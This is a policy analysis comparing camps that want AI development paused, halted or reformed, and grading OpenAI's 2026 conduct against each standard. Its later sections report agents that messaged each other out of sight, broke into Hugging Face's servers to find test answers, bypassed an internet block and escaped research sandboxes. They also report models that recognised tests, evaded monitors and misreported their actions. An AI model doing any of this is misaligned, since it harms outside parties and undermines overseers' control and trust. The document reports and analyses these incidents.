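The creators also signed for different reasons. One cited the July attack on Hugging Face, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third was worried about misinformation. Their signatures can show lawmakers that many people are uneasy about AI, but they are weak evidence of which rule those people would support. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures in Washington and Brussels. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wants a pause on frontier training, so lawmakers may hear two different requests from the same organization.

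### Whether "never" and "not yet" give the same advice

Some commenters under Max Tegmark's post on the two camps argued that people who want a permanent ban and people who would wait until superintelligence is safe should do the same things for now. MIRI is clearly in the second group. MIRI's Bourgon thinks a superintelligence that people could steer might be the best thing humanity ever did for its future. He also regrets that governments slowed nuclear power so severely, because the world gave up large benefits without good reason. PauseAI is closer to the line between the two groups. Da Rui and Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligence "until or unless" it knows how to keep it under control, which leaves open that it may never know how.

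Both groups would oppose a lab training a much stronger general model next month, which is the most urgent decision. Both can also sign the Superintelligence Statement in good faith. It calls for a prohibition that is "not lifted before" its conditions hold, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. These are minimum conditions, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign now and argue later that the ban should stay. Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the statement as not even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, would prohibit superintelligence "until" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, which sounds more like a promise to lift the ban.

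The advice already differs on alignment research, however. MIRI's draft allows some safety tests above its training limit, and Soares excused alignment researchers whose work incidentally speeds up AI. These exceptions make sense if the research might one day let people build superintelligence safely. Someone who never wants superintelligence built would object that the same research brings it closer, and would accept that risk only for work that makes existing systems safer. An alignment researcher deciding now whether to join Anthropic could get opposite advice from people who hold these two views.

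People who want superintelligence eventually would also draft a different treaty from people who want a permanent ban. The first group needs a way to lift the ban, and experts who still know enough to judge when that would be safe. The vetoes that could keep MIRI's halt in place forever are a problem for this group, though a supporter of a permanent ban might consider them the best part of the agreement.

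The groups may also disagree about whether losing superintelligence forever would be worse than risking extinction. Someone who agrees with wolajacy that it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction could support a short pause, but would oppose measures that made a restart unlikely. A supporter of a permanent ban would welcome such measures, which include dismantling the factories that make AI chips. Negotiators could have to decide whether to adopt them early on, long before anyone claims to have solved alignment.

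The two groups can therefore organize a protest or oppose a particular training run together without settling the question, but they would have trouble writing the treaty.

The table gives each group's answers to the five questions. It leaves out PauseAI US, because its answers may differ from PauseAI's.

| Group | What stops? | Who stops? | What triggers it? | Does it depend on others? | What permits a restart? |
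|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training of stronger general-purpose models, and research that would improve them | All labs in the countries that join, led by the United States and China | An agreement, as soon as governments can reach one | Yes; its chief executive thinks a lone stop would help little | A radically better understanding of how to build superintelligence safely; under the draft, both leading governments must also consent |
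| PauseAI | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Labs in every UN member state, though one country can go first | None; countries should start now | A long pause does, a short national one doesn't | Guaranteed safety and democratic control, which may never come |
| ControlAI (2024 plan) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, through national laws and then an international system | None; countries should start now | National laws can come first | The plan aimed for 20 years without superintelligence |
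| Stop AI | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | None; the ban is permanent | "Never build" doesn't settle whether one lab must stop first | Nothing |
| Stop the AI Race | AI development | Each company that makes the promise | Every other company agrees to pause | Yes | Not stated |
| Team Human | Smarter-than-human AI; other frontier development slows down | Labs in the United States, China and other major countries | An international agreement | Yes | Scientific agreement that smarter-than-human AI is safe, and public consent; no condition for ending the general slowdown |

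## Where critics who engage with the labs stand

Unlike most campaigners for a halt, many critics of the labs deal with them directly by working at a lab, evaluating its models, advising it, or answering its proposals in detail. Some of these critics oppose a halt. Others would welcome a halt, or at least a drastic slowdown, and engage with the labs because they don't expect either to happen.

A critic who engages with the labs may have a working plan that differs from their first choice. Their first choice is what they think governments and companies should do if enough of them were willing. Their working plan is what they spend their time on, given what they expect to happen. Two critics can therefore both support a 60-day waiting period even if one thinks it is about right and the other thinks it is far too little.

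### What people inside the labs would prefer

Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, urged lab employees who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to say so publicly. The replies, from 2025, show how much lab employees differ:

- An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities thought a global moratorium on all capability progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement. This person's own first choice was probably a slowdown to between a fifth and a tenth of the current speed, with the option of a pause.
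- An OpenAI employee felt good about accelerating capabilities and opposed a pause, partly because computing power would build up until somebody lifted it. This person would still support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.
- Leo Gao of OpenAI wished the world could coordinate not to race to superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with Gao's wish but didn't think a ban was "remotely politically tractable".

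Among these critics, the Anthropic employee's working plan differs most from their first choice. They see the acceleration from their work as a harm, but think the work is probably good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence. They would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but they doubt that those people reason as they do. This is one person's conditional pledge, so many employees could each be waiting for the others to quit.

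This employee put their confidence in the moratorium at about 70%, rising to 80% if it began later. They would be much more pessimistic if it didn't cover better hardware and algorithms. They weren't campaigning for it in 2025 because voters didn't seem ready, but they were keen to prepare to push for it after a serious warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a warning, so the same reasoning might now support a campaign.

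The comment thread shows that someone can work at a lab, even on capabilities, and still prefer a worldwide stop to the present course. People chose whether to reply, so the thread can't show how common any of these views is.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project has published both its first choice and its opinion of the reforms on offer. In December 2026 Lifland set out what he thinks the United States should do, in this order:

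1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which buys time and shows China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either on the lines of *AI 2040*'s Plan A or through a full shutdown like MIRI's.
3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens. Development would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

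Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A domestic slowdown can't provide that much time, so he thinks the United States probably needs a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". He wants the growth AI could bring, but thinks people have to avoid the risks to enjoy it.

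The order includes a rule for what to do when nobody follows, which PauseAI's proposal lacks. It is close to Geoffrey Irving's limited pause, with a country in place of a company, and has a similar drawback. If the talks lasted six months, the United States would, by MIRI's estimate, begin the third step with little lead left. Chinese negotiators would know this and might drag out the talks. The AI Futures Project could reply that a lead of a few months would never provide the years it thinks safety needs, so it is worth giving up for a chance of a deal. That reply is convincing if alignment does need years, but much less so if Amodei is right that one or two years would make a large difference.

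The first step also faces a legal obstacle. The AI Futures Project said, in a passage a reader quoted on its blog, that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development with little setup. The reader objected that no law allows this. Amodei's request for a law granting a similar power suggests that the government's current authority is at least unclear. If so, "as soon as possible" could mean after Congress has acted.

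Lifland nevertheless welcomed much of what Amodei proposed in November. He called the 60 to 90 day waiting period a good first step, though he wants a longer one, and thought even Anthropic's 14-day version would give people practice with the technique. This is consistent with wanting a stop, because he thinks the reforms are better than none but fall short of what the world needs.

The two goals would conflict only if winning the reforms made a stop harder to get. Legislators who had just passed a waiting period might feel they had dealt with the problem. But a waiting period would also teach officials to tell when a lab is using a new model for research, a skill they would also need during a pause. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger. Kokotajlo keeps stating his first choice anyway. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he said it is still good to tell an audience what would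 actually be good, even if they probably won't listen.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its work is useful mainly if somebody builds such systems, but its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, called *AI 2040*'s Plan A a good plan, or at least the best that anyone has written up. He said that it "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

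Greenblatt's reason is that Plan A would still do much good if governments carried it out partially or badly. He thinks verification and very strong transparency, the core of the plan, would help a lot by themselves. Better ways of checking data centers would therefore help both the full deal and a weaker one. MIRI's draft would lose more of its benefit if carried out partially, because a partial ban on research could move the research elsewhere.

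His support counts for a little less as an outside review because Mowshowitz lists him among the people behind the plan. He also isn't supporting a halt in MIRI's sense, since Plan A lets development continue under joint rules after an initial pause. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, called the publication the best summary of the range of possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. This praise is more limited, since it doesn't show which plan he would choose.

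### METR

Beth Barnes founded METR, which evaluates models for the leading labs. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reproduces a 2026 statement she addressed to people who assume that experts must have the situation under control. She wrote that the experts do not. She thinks the world is probably on track to develop AI capable of causing human extinction or permanently disempowering people, quite possibly within a few years, and that any "reasonable" civilization would be going much more slowly.

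In 2025, Barnes explained her tolerance for risk to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. She expected most people to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilization. That standard is at least as strict as the one Malo Bourgon of MIRI has given, so a greater tolerance for risk doesn't explain why Barnes works closely with the labs while Bourgon campaigns for them to stop.

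But her statement leaves most of the five questions open. She asks for slower and more careful work without saying that any of it should stop. She also doesn't say who should slow down first or how anyone would know that it was safe to speed up. Haggstrom himself concludes that polite requests to lab leaders won't be enough and that the world needs legislation and binding international agreements.

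METR's working plan is to measure the danger. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues for periodic assessments of a whole company, which it finds more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at public release. A company can run a dangerous system internally for months before releasing anything, so an assessment tied to releases would come too late.

Barnes's close contact with the labs gives her evidence that campaigners don't have. She reports that models regularly violate what users intend, that labs train on things they meant to avoid, and that METR can't build tests fast enough or carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. Evaluators who can't keep up with the labs can't be the main protection against them, so her working plan may not be enough on its own. METR's limited capacity is also a practical argument for her first choice,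 since slower development would let evaluators catch up.

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

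The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Their request is close to MIRI's idea of an off switch. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that he had talked to many signatories and "they don't want a pause."

An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (about 2%). The percentages are approximate because they rely on staff totals from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at higher rates. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

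OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, so signing it wasn't much of an act of dissent. It is better evidence that worry about the speed of automated AI research has become normal inside these companies. The comments that signatories added differ a great deal:

- *Leo Gao (OpenAI)* thinks people must coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive.
- *Micah Carroll (OpenAI)* thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development.
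- *Dean Ball (OpenAI)* doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.
- *John Schulman (Thinking Machines)* wants labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.
- *Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence)* thinks the idea works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.
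- *viemccoy (OpenAI)*, who posts under that name, opposes stopping and promises to fight any pause that would last forever.

Gao and viemccoy could both sign the letter because it asked for tools that one of them would use now and the other might never use. The word "pace" also made it easier for both to sign. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On Eth's reading, a signatory could be content with the present speed of progress and object only to a sudden explosion. Gao, in the comment, asks for the brakes. So we can't tell from a signature whether someone wants development to go slower than it does today.

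Some lab leaders have moved further in their own statements. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neither man called for his own company to stop even if its rivals continued.

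MIRI's Nate Soares thought the letter was progress but "still softpedaling". He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or at least 90%. He compared the letter to one from engineers who disagree in the same way about a bridge's chance of collapsing, and who begin by saying it could greatly improve commutes. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

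### Whether the gap misleads people

A politician who hears only about working plans could easily conclude that the experts want modest reforms. People who favor a halt think this has already happened, and they blame the labs and some of the researchers who deal with them.

Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, calls the problem a "candor gap". He judges a company by its average statement, giving more weight to the statements it promotes most. Bensinger points out that Amodei was answering a question on stage when he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Few people outside the field would realize that the phrase might include human extinction, and Anthropic doesn't put a warning like that at the top of its website.

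Greenblatt made a similar criticism of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wished Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do from what Amodei thinks should happen when political will is limited. He guessed that Amodei would support very strong government action if enough people wanted it. Amodei has since called a stop undesirable as well as infeasible, so the guess may have been too generous, at least about stopping. Greenblatt isn't campaigning for the halt MIRI proposes, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as a campaigner's tactic.

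Soares also directs the charge at researchers. In the thread under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, he argued that saying "there's lots of risk" is very different from asking the world to shut everyone down, including one's own employer. He had heard that several elected officials noticed when people at the labs didn't ask for a shutdown. Labs also cite alignment research as a reason to let them continue. Soares calls it "alignmentwashing" when a lab won't let its alignment researchers tell the public that the race is insane, and he thinks those researchers should consider leaving and explaining why.

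Nanda replies that he doesn't think alignment is so hard that every plan on the present path will fail, so he isn't hiding his views by staying silent about a ban. He also expects public statements to reduce his influence, because senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them on important decisions. He doubted that speaking out would achieve much when famous scientists already do so, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees had been willing to call for every lab, including their own, to be shut down.

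Company press rules limit what Nanda can say in interviews, and he conceded that a podcast listener who assumes he is speaking freely "may make some incorrect inferences". He considers this a real drawback but thinks his influence inside Google DeepMind outweighs it. Soares agrees that some listeners get the wrong impression, but disagrees that Nanda's influence justifies it. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because they see few of the decisions Nanda might have changed. Soares also conceded that a researcher without a public profile probably does more good by arguing openly inside the company.

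Another participant, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. This person argued that most people repeat whatever seems safe to say, so quiet influence can strengthen a taboo that a few people could break by speaking honestly. They thought people had broken the taboo this way in Washington after the release of ChatGPT. Someone else replied that minds changed there because everyone could try ChatGPT, and that brave statements had little to do with it.

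*Pacing the Frontier* is a partial test of this argument. Well over a thousand employees, including Nanda, signed a public statement about dangerous acceleration, and two of the largest labs endorsed it. Speaking publicly seems safer than it was in 2025. But the signatories asked for much less than a shutdown, so Nanda may still have been right about the 50.

Fear of an employer can't explain all the reluctance to sign. Organizers report in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* that they circulated a statement mostly among alignment researchers outside the frontier labs, and that some who agreed with it still declined to sign.

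Campaigners also sometimes wrongly think others are complacent. Bensinger once read a critical review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares and thought the reviewer was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger thanked him for the correction. Shlegeris thinks people at MIRI often make this mistake: when somebody says that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, they hear a claim that a plan guarantees it.

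This weakens the accusation of dishonesty but supports the request for plainer speech. If a specialist with 13 years at MIRI can misread a reviewer's position, a legislator surely can too. Critics could prevent much of the confusion by stating both positions together, as Lifland and the Anthropic employee did.

### Whether low odds justify working on something else

Most of these critics say the gap exists because their first choice probably won't happen. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, examines this reason in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks a wiser civilization would restrain AI development a good deal. He says that if someone accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but refuses to prepare for a slowdown, their plan for that case is "to die". But he also disagrees with people who want the AI safety community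 to give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

Carlsmith argues that the race may be easier to stop than people think. In an example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. You have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would do better to go slowly too. Restraint is then worthwhile for each country even without a treaty, as long as it has good reason to expect the other to go slowly.

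A country might need little confidence that its rival will go slowly to justify doing the same. Suppose only survival matters and each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush, which makes the risk 55%. Going slowly lowers a country's risk by 40 percentage points if the rival also goes slowly and raises it by 5 if the rival rushes, so it is the better choice when the chance that the rival goes slowly is above 5/45, or about 11%. A government that cared a lot about which country won would need more confidence, and Carlsmith warns that a country that doesn't believe in the danger might rush whatever anyone else did.

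Saying that a stop is hopeless can help make it so, because each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other. Engaged critics therefore have a reason not to present their working plan as the only realistic one. Their forecasts can also change quickly. After *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Kokotajlo revised his guesses about which plan the world would follow and became noticeably more hopeful, though he stressed that they were only guesses.

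The table sets out three of these positions. The Anthropic employee's answers date from 2025.

| Question | AI Futures Project: first choice | AI Futures Project: working plan | METR's Barnes: first choice | METR's Barnes: working plan | Anthropic employee: first choice | Anthropic employee: working plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | AI research and development | Use of new models for AI research during a waiting period; research compute above a cap | Nothing named; development goes much more slowly | Nothing; METR tests models and assesses companies | Nothing at first; progress falls to a fifth or a tenth of its speed, with the option of a pause | Nothing; the employee works on capabilities |
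| Who stops? | US labs, then labs in other countries under a deal | US frontier labs | Not stated | Nobody | Labs worldwide | Nobody, unless the employee quits |
| What triggers it? | Nothing further; as soon as possible | A law, then each significantly better model | Nothing further; she thinks development is already too fast | Nothing; companies and governments decide how to use the findings | Enough political will | The employee would probably quit if many staff at other labs felt the same |
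| Does it depend on others? | The opening pause doesn't; a lasting slowdown does | Not on China | Not stated | No | Yes | Yes |
| What permits a restart? | High confidence that developers can build safely, or failed talks and a China determined to race | The end of the waiting period; no date for lifting the cap | Not stated | Not applicable | Not stated | Not applicable |

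## Judging a lab by each standard

OpenAI is a useful test case because it paused some of its training twice and shelved one flagship model between July and December 2026. In the same period, its agents broke into another company's systems and it released two other flagship models. Someone who wants better practices could call this a fairly good record for a lab under pressure, while someone who wants a halt could call it a series of warnings that OpenAI didn't take seriously enough.

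### The attack and the August pause

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on an internal server for installing software in May, and also reached the internet through it. They were supposed to work separately and offline. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the server in early July didn't know that agents had used it as a message board. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

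The tests came from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They searched other companies' systems for the answers, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

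Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for caution: the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

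OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

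*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that only about five days separated the restart from the release. This is weaker evidence of haste than it seems, because the restarted run was for future versions of Astra. It does show that OpenAI was already working on a successor before the public had tried the original.

### Whether the testers could tell that Astra was safe

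Rodriguez makes a more serious accusation. She says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports part of this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo saw little misbehavior, but concluded that its results weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra recognized so many tests and Apollo had so little time. OpenAI published this conclusion and released the model.

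But Apollo was commenting on its own results. Rodriguez treats its comment as a judgment by testers in general about safety as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did reach a clear and worrying finding. In simulated hacking tasks, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more clearly.

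According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI reported in late September that Astra had completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. It also warned that Astra may have acted differently because the model suspected it was being run in a simulation.

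OpenAI justified the release partly by comparing Astra with Sol. In a simulation that replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. The gap was about as large when researchers excluded every case where either model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test. This is the best answer to Rodriguez because it suggests that Astra wasn't simply better at spotting tests, but it is incomplete, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI admitted that Astra reveals less about misbehavior in its reasoning than Sol does, and can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

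The LessWrong critic understates Astra's improvement by reporting that Sol falsified data in 0.36% of runs in one of Apollo's tests. The figure in the system card is 36%, compared with 0.17% for Astra. Apollo's caution about its own results applies to this comparison too.

Rodriguez is therefore partly right. One outside tester couldn't tell from its results whether Astra was aligned, and OpenAI went ahead based on other evidence, much of which it had produced itself.

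### The second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

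During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

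On 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut off internet access for the models in training. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses they found in a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

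Meanwhile OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported its actions. Astra wasn't the model that escaped in September. OpenAI's *Release* page shows that it introduced a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, so the training pause didn't stop the company from launching products.

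OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for helping to improve AI. The company tightened the default limits on hacking help so much that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. It had also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them.

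OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were less reassuring. The model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and it more often left out obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for misreporting, so outsiders may wonder whether it held the new model to the same standard. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for reporting such problems plainly. He thought its precautions were "not nothing" but didn't expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

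### Four verdicts on the same acts

Each verdict in the table applies a position's rule to what OpenAI did. Individual supporters might disagree with some of the verdicts. The last column uses the strict version of a unilateral stop, which is permanent refusal.

| What OpenAI did | Practice reform | Threshold-triggered pause | Halt under an international agreement | Unilateral stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
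| Missed the warning signs in May | Bad: staff didn't pass on the warning, and monitoring didn't cover the tests | Bad, but OpenAI hadn't put any model at the Critical level, so the rule didn't require a pause | Bad, and a sign that labs don't understand what they build | Bad, and a reason to stop at once |
| Paused some training in August | Good: it used the time to improve security | Good: a Critical model might arrive before its safeguards | Welcome, but rivals carried on | Good, but it should have stopped everything |
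| Restarted the large run on 28 August | Acceptable if the fixes worked | Acceptable only if the safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself | Harmful, though a lone stop wouldn't have ended the race | Wrong |
| Released GPT-6 Astra with limits | Acceptable, with doubts about monitoring | Disputed, because the evidence on safeguards was incomplete | Less important than training its successor | Wrong to have built it at all |
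| Paused in September and resumed after 11 days | Good, but slow to stop the run, and outsiders hadn't verified all the fixes | Good to pause; the restart needed an independent check | Welcome, but far too short | Right to stop, wrong to resume |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Very good | Good: it held back a model that failed its tests | Good for users, but frontier training continued | Not enough |
| Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Mixed: honest about its faults, but harder to oversee | Doubtful: more dangerous capability and weaker evidence of safety | Bad: it brings automated AI research closer | Wrong |

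The first row is a problem for threshold-triggered pauses. OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical before Astra, so its framework didn't yet require safeguards during development. An internal model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack. OpenAI could have followed its threshold perfectly and still let the attack happen. Ordinary precautions, such as monitoring every test, would have been more likely to prevent it.

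### Where the verdicts agree

Supporters of all four positions have reasons to condemn a lab for hiding information. Other labs can't fix a fault they haven't heard of, and a threshold is useless if a company hides its test results. Governments negotiating a halt need to know what the labs have built. A lab that stops to raise awareness has to tell people why it stopped.

OpenAI's record on disclosure is better than its record on security. It admitted its role in the attack a day after discovering it, published Apollo's doubts, and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The failure in May looks like poor communication inside the company, although the account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. It was slower to explain the October restart, giving details three weeks afterward.

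A broken commitment would also count against OpenAI under every standard. Even someone who thinks a company's promises are far too weak has reason to care whether it keeps them, because a treaty would depend on the same company obeying much stricter rules. The clearest candidate is a rule OpenAI described in August, under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September the run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert, which broke the rule if the alert belonged to the most severe class.

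The agreement ends when OpenAI starts again, because a reformer can accept a restart once the company has fixed the faults, while someone who thinks building is wrong can't. Releasing a model with limits divides people in a similar way, since the limits reduce misuse by customers but don't slow the next training run.

### What changes a verdict

People judge the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra differently depending on whether they are assessing the lab's conduct or its decision to build the model. A reformer would credit the company for testing the model, finding it inadequate and giving up a planned product. Someone who thinks nobody should be training stronger models would object, however good the testing was, that the company had built a model it couldn't trust and carried on training others.

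Verdicts also depend on whether one lab can do what a standard requires. OpenAI could have monitored the ExploitGym tests without anyone's permission. It could also refuse to build frontier AI, though it would give up an enormous amount, but it can't arrange a worldwide halt. If MIRI's Malo Bourgon is right about the effect of one lab stopping alone, staying paused in August would have achieved little by itself. Someone who wants a worldwide halt may therefore judge the restart less harshly than someone who thinks each lab has a duty to refuse to build frontier AI.

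Nobody outside OpenAI could have made it stay paused. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, and cites the August pause as evidence that it means this. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay, but not what it would do if the fixes took a year and a rival was about to overtake it.

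That pressure is real. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. A supporter of threshold-triggered pauses could approve of the restart much more confidently if a regulator had ordered the August pause and decided when it ended, even with the same engineering fixes.

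Someone who wants a collective stop may care most about the lab's effect on everyone else. OpenAI helped by describing the attack in detail and calling it a "warning shot" for the world, which gives governments something firmer to act on than a hypothetical scenario. It has also asked for mandatory national safety rules. But each new Astra gives rivals a reason to hurry, and in its August announcement OpenAI did not offer to extend the pause if other labs joined. Such an offer would have turned a security measure into the kind of limited unilateral pause that Geoffrey Irving recommends, and he could then have accepted a restart if no other lab had joined.

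Control Room might help or hinder a halt. A company that can quickly find and stop its own AI workloads could more easily obey a legal halt, and inspectors might one day use the same records to check compliance. But a company could also cite the system to argue that no halt is necessary.

### How much time alignment needs

Much of the disagreement about resuming is about how long it would take to learn to build much stronger AI safely. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

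Amodei and Lifland have slightly different targets. If a year or two cut the chance of disaster from 25% to 10%, that could meet Amodei's target of greatly reducing the risk, but not Lifland's target of making it very small. But they do disagree about the facts. Amodei also believes the risks can become very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Neither has shown how he arrived at his number of years.

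The table compares the time needed with Amodei's figure of six to 12 months for the lead over China. It assumes that the United States can spend the whole lead on safety. Lifland doesn't give an exact number, so the table uses ten years for "many".

| Extra time alignment needs | Missing after using a 12-month lead | Missing after using a 6-month lead | What could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
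| 1 year | None | 6 months | Export controls that widen the lead |
| 2 years | 1 year | 18 months | A much wider lead, or a limited deal with China |
| 10 years | 9 years | 9.5 years | Realistically, only an international agreement |

A single lab's lead over its American rivals is even shorter. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total and didn't stop all its progress. Even if they had, they would have provided about 7% of the time needed under Amodei's lower estimate, and less than 1% of ten years.

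OpenAI's experience partly supports each side. Within weeks of the attack, its researchers had a new test in which models working on impossible hacking tasks could cheat by attacking a planted target. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it hadn't built training exercises specifically for this test. If labs can correct a serious fault that quickly, a year or two of concentrated work might achieve a great deal.

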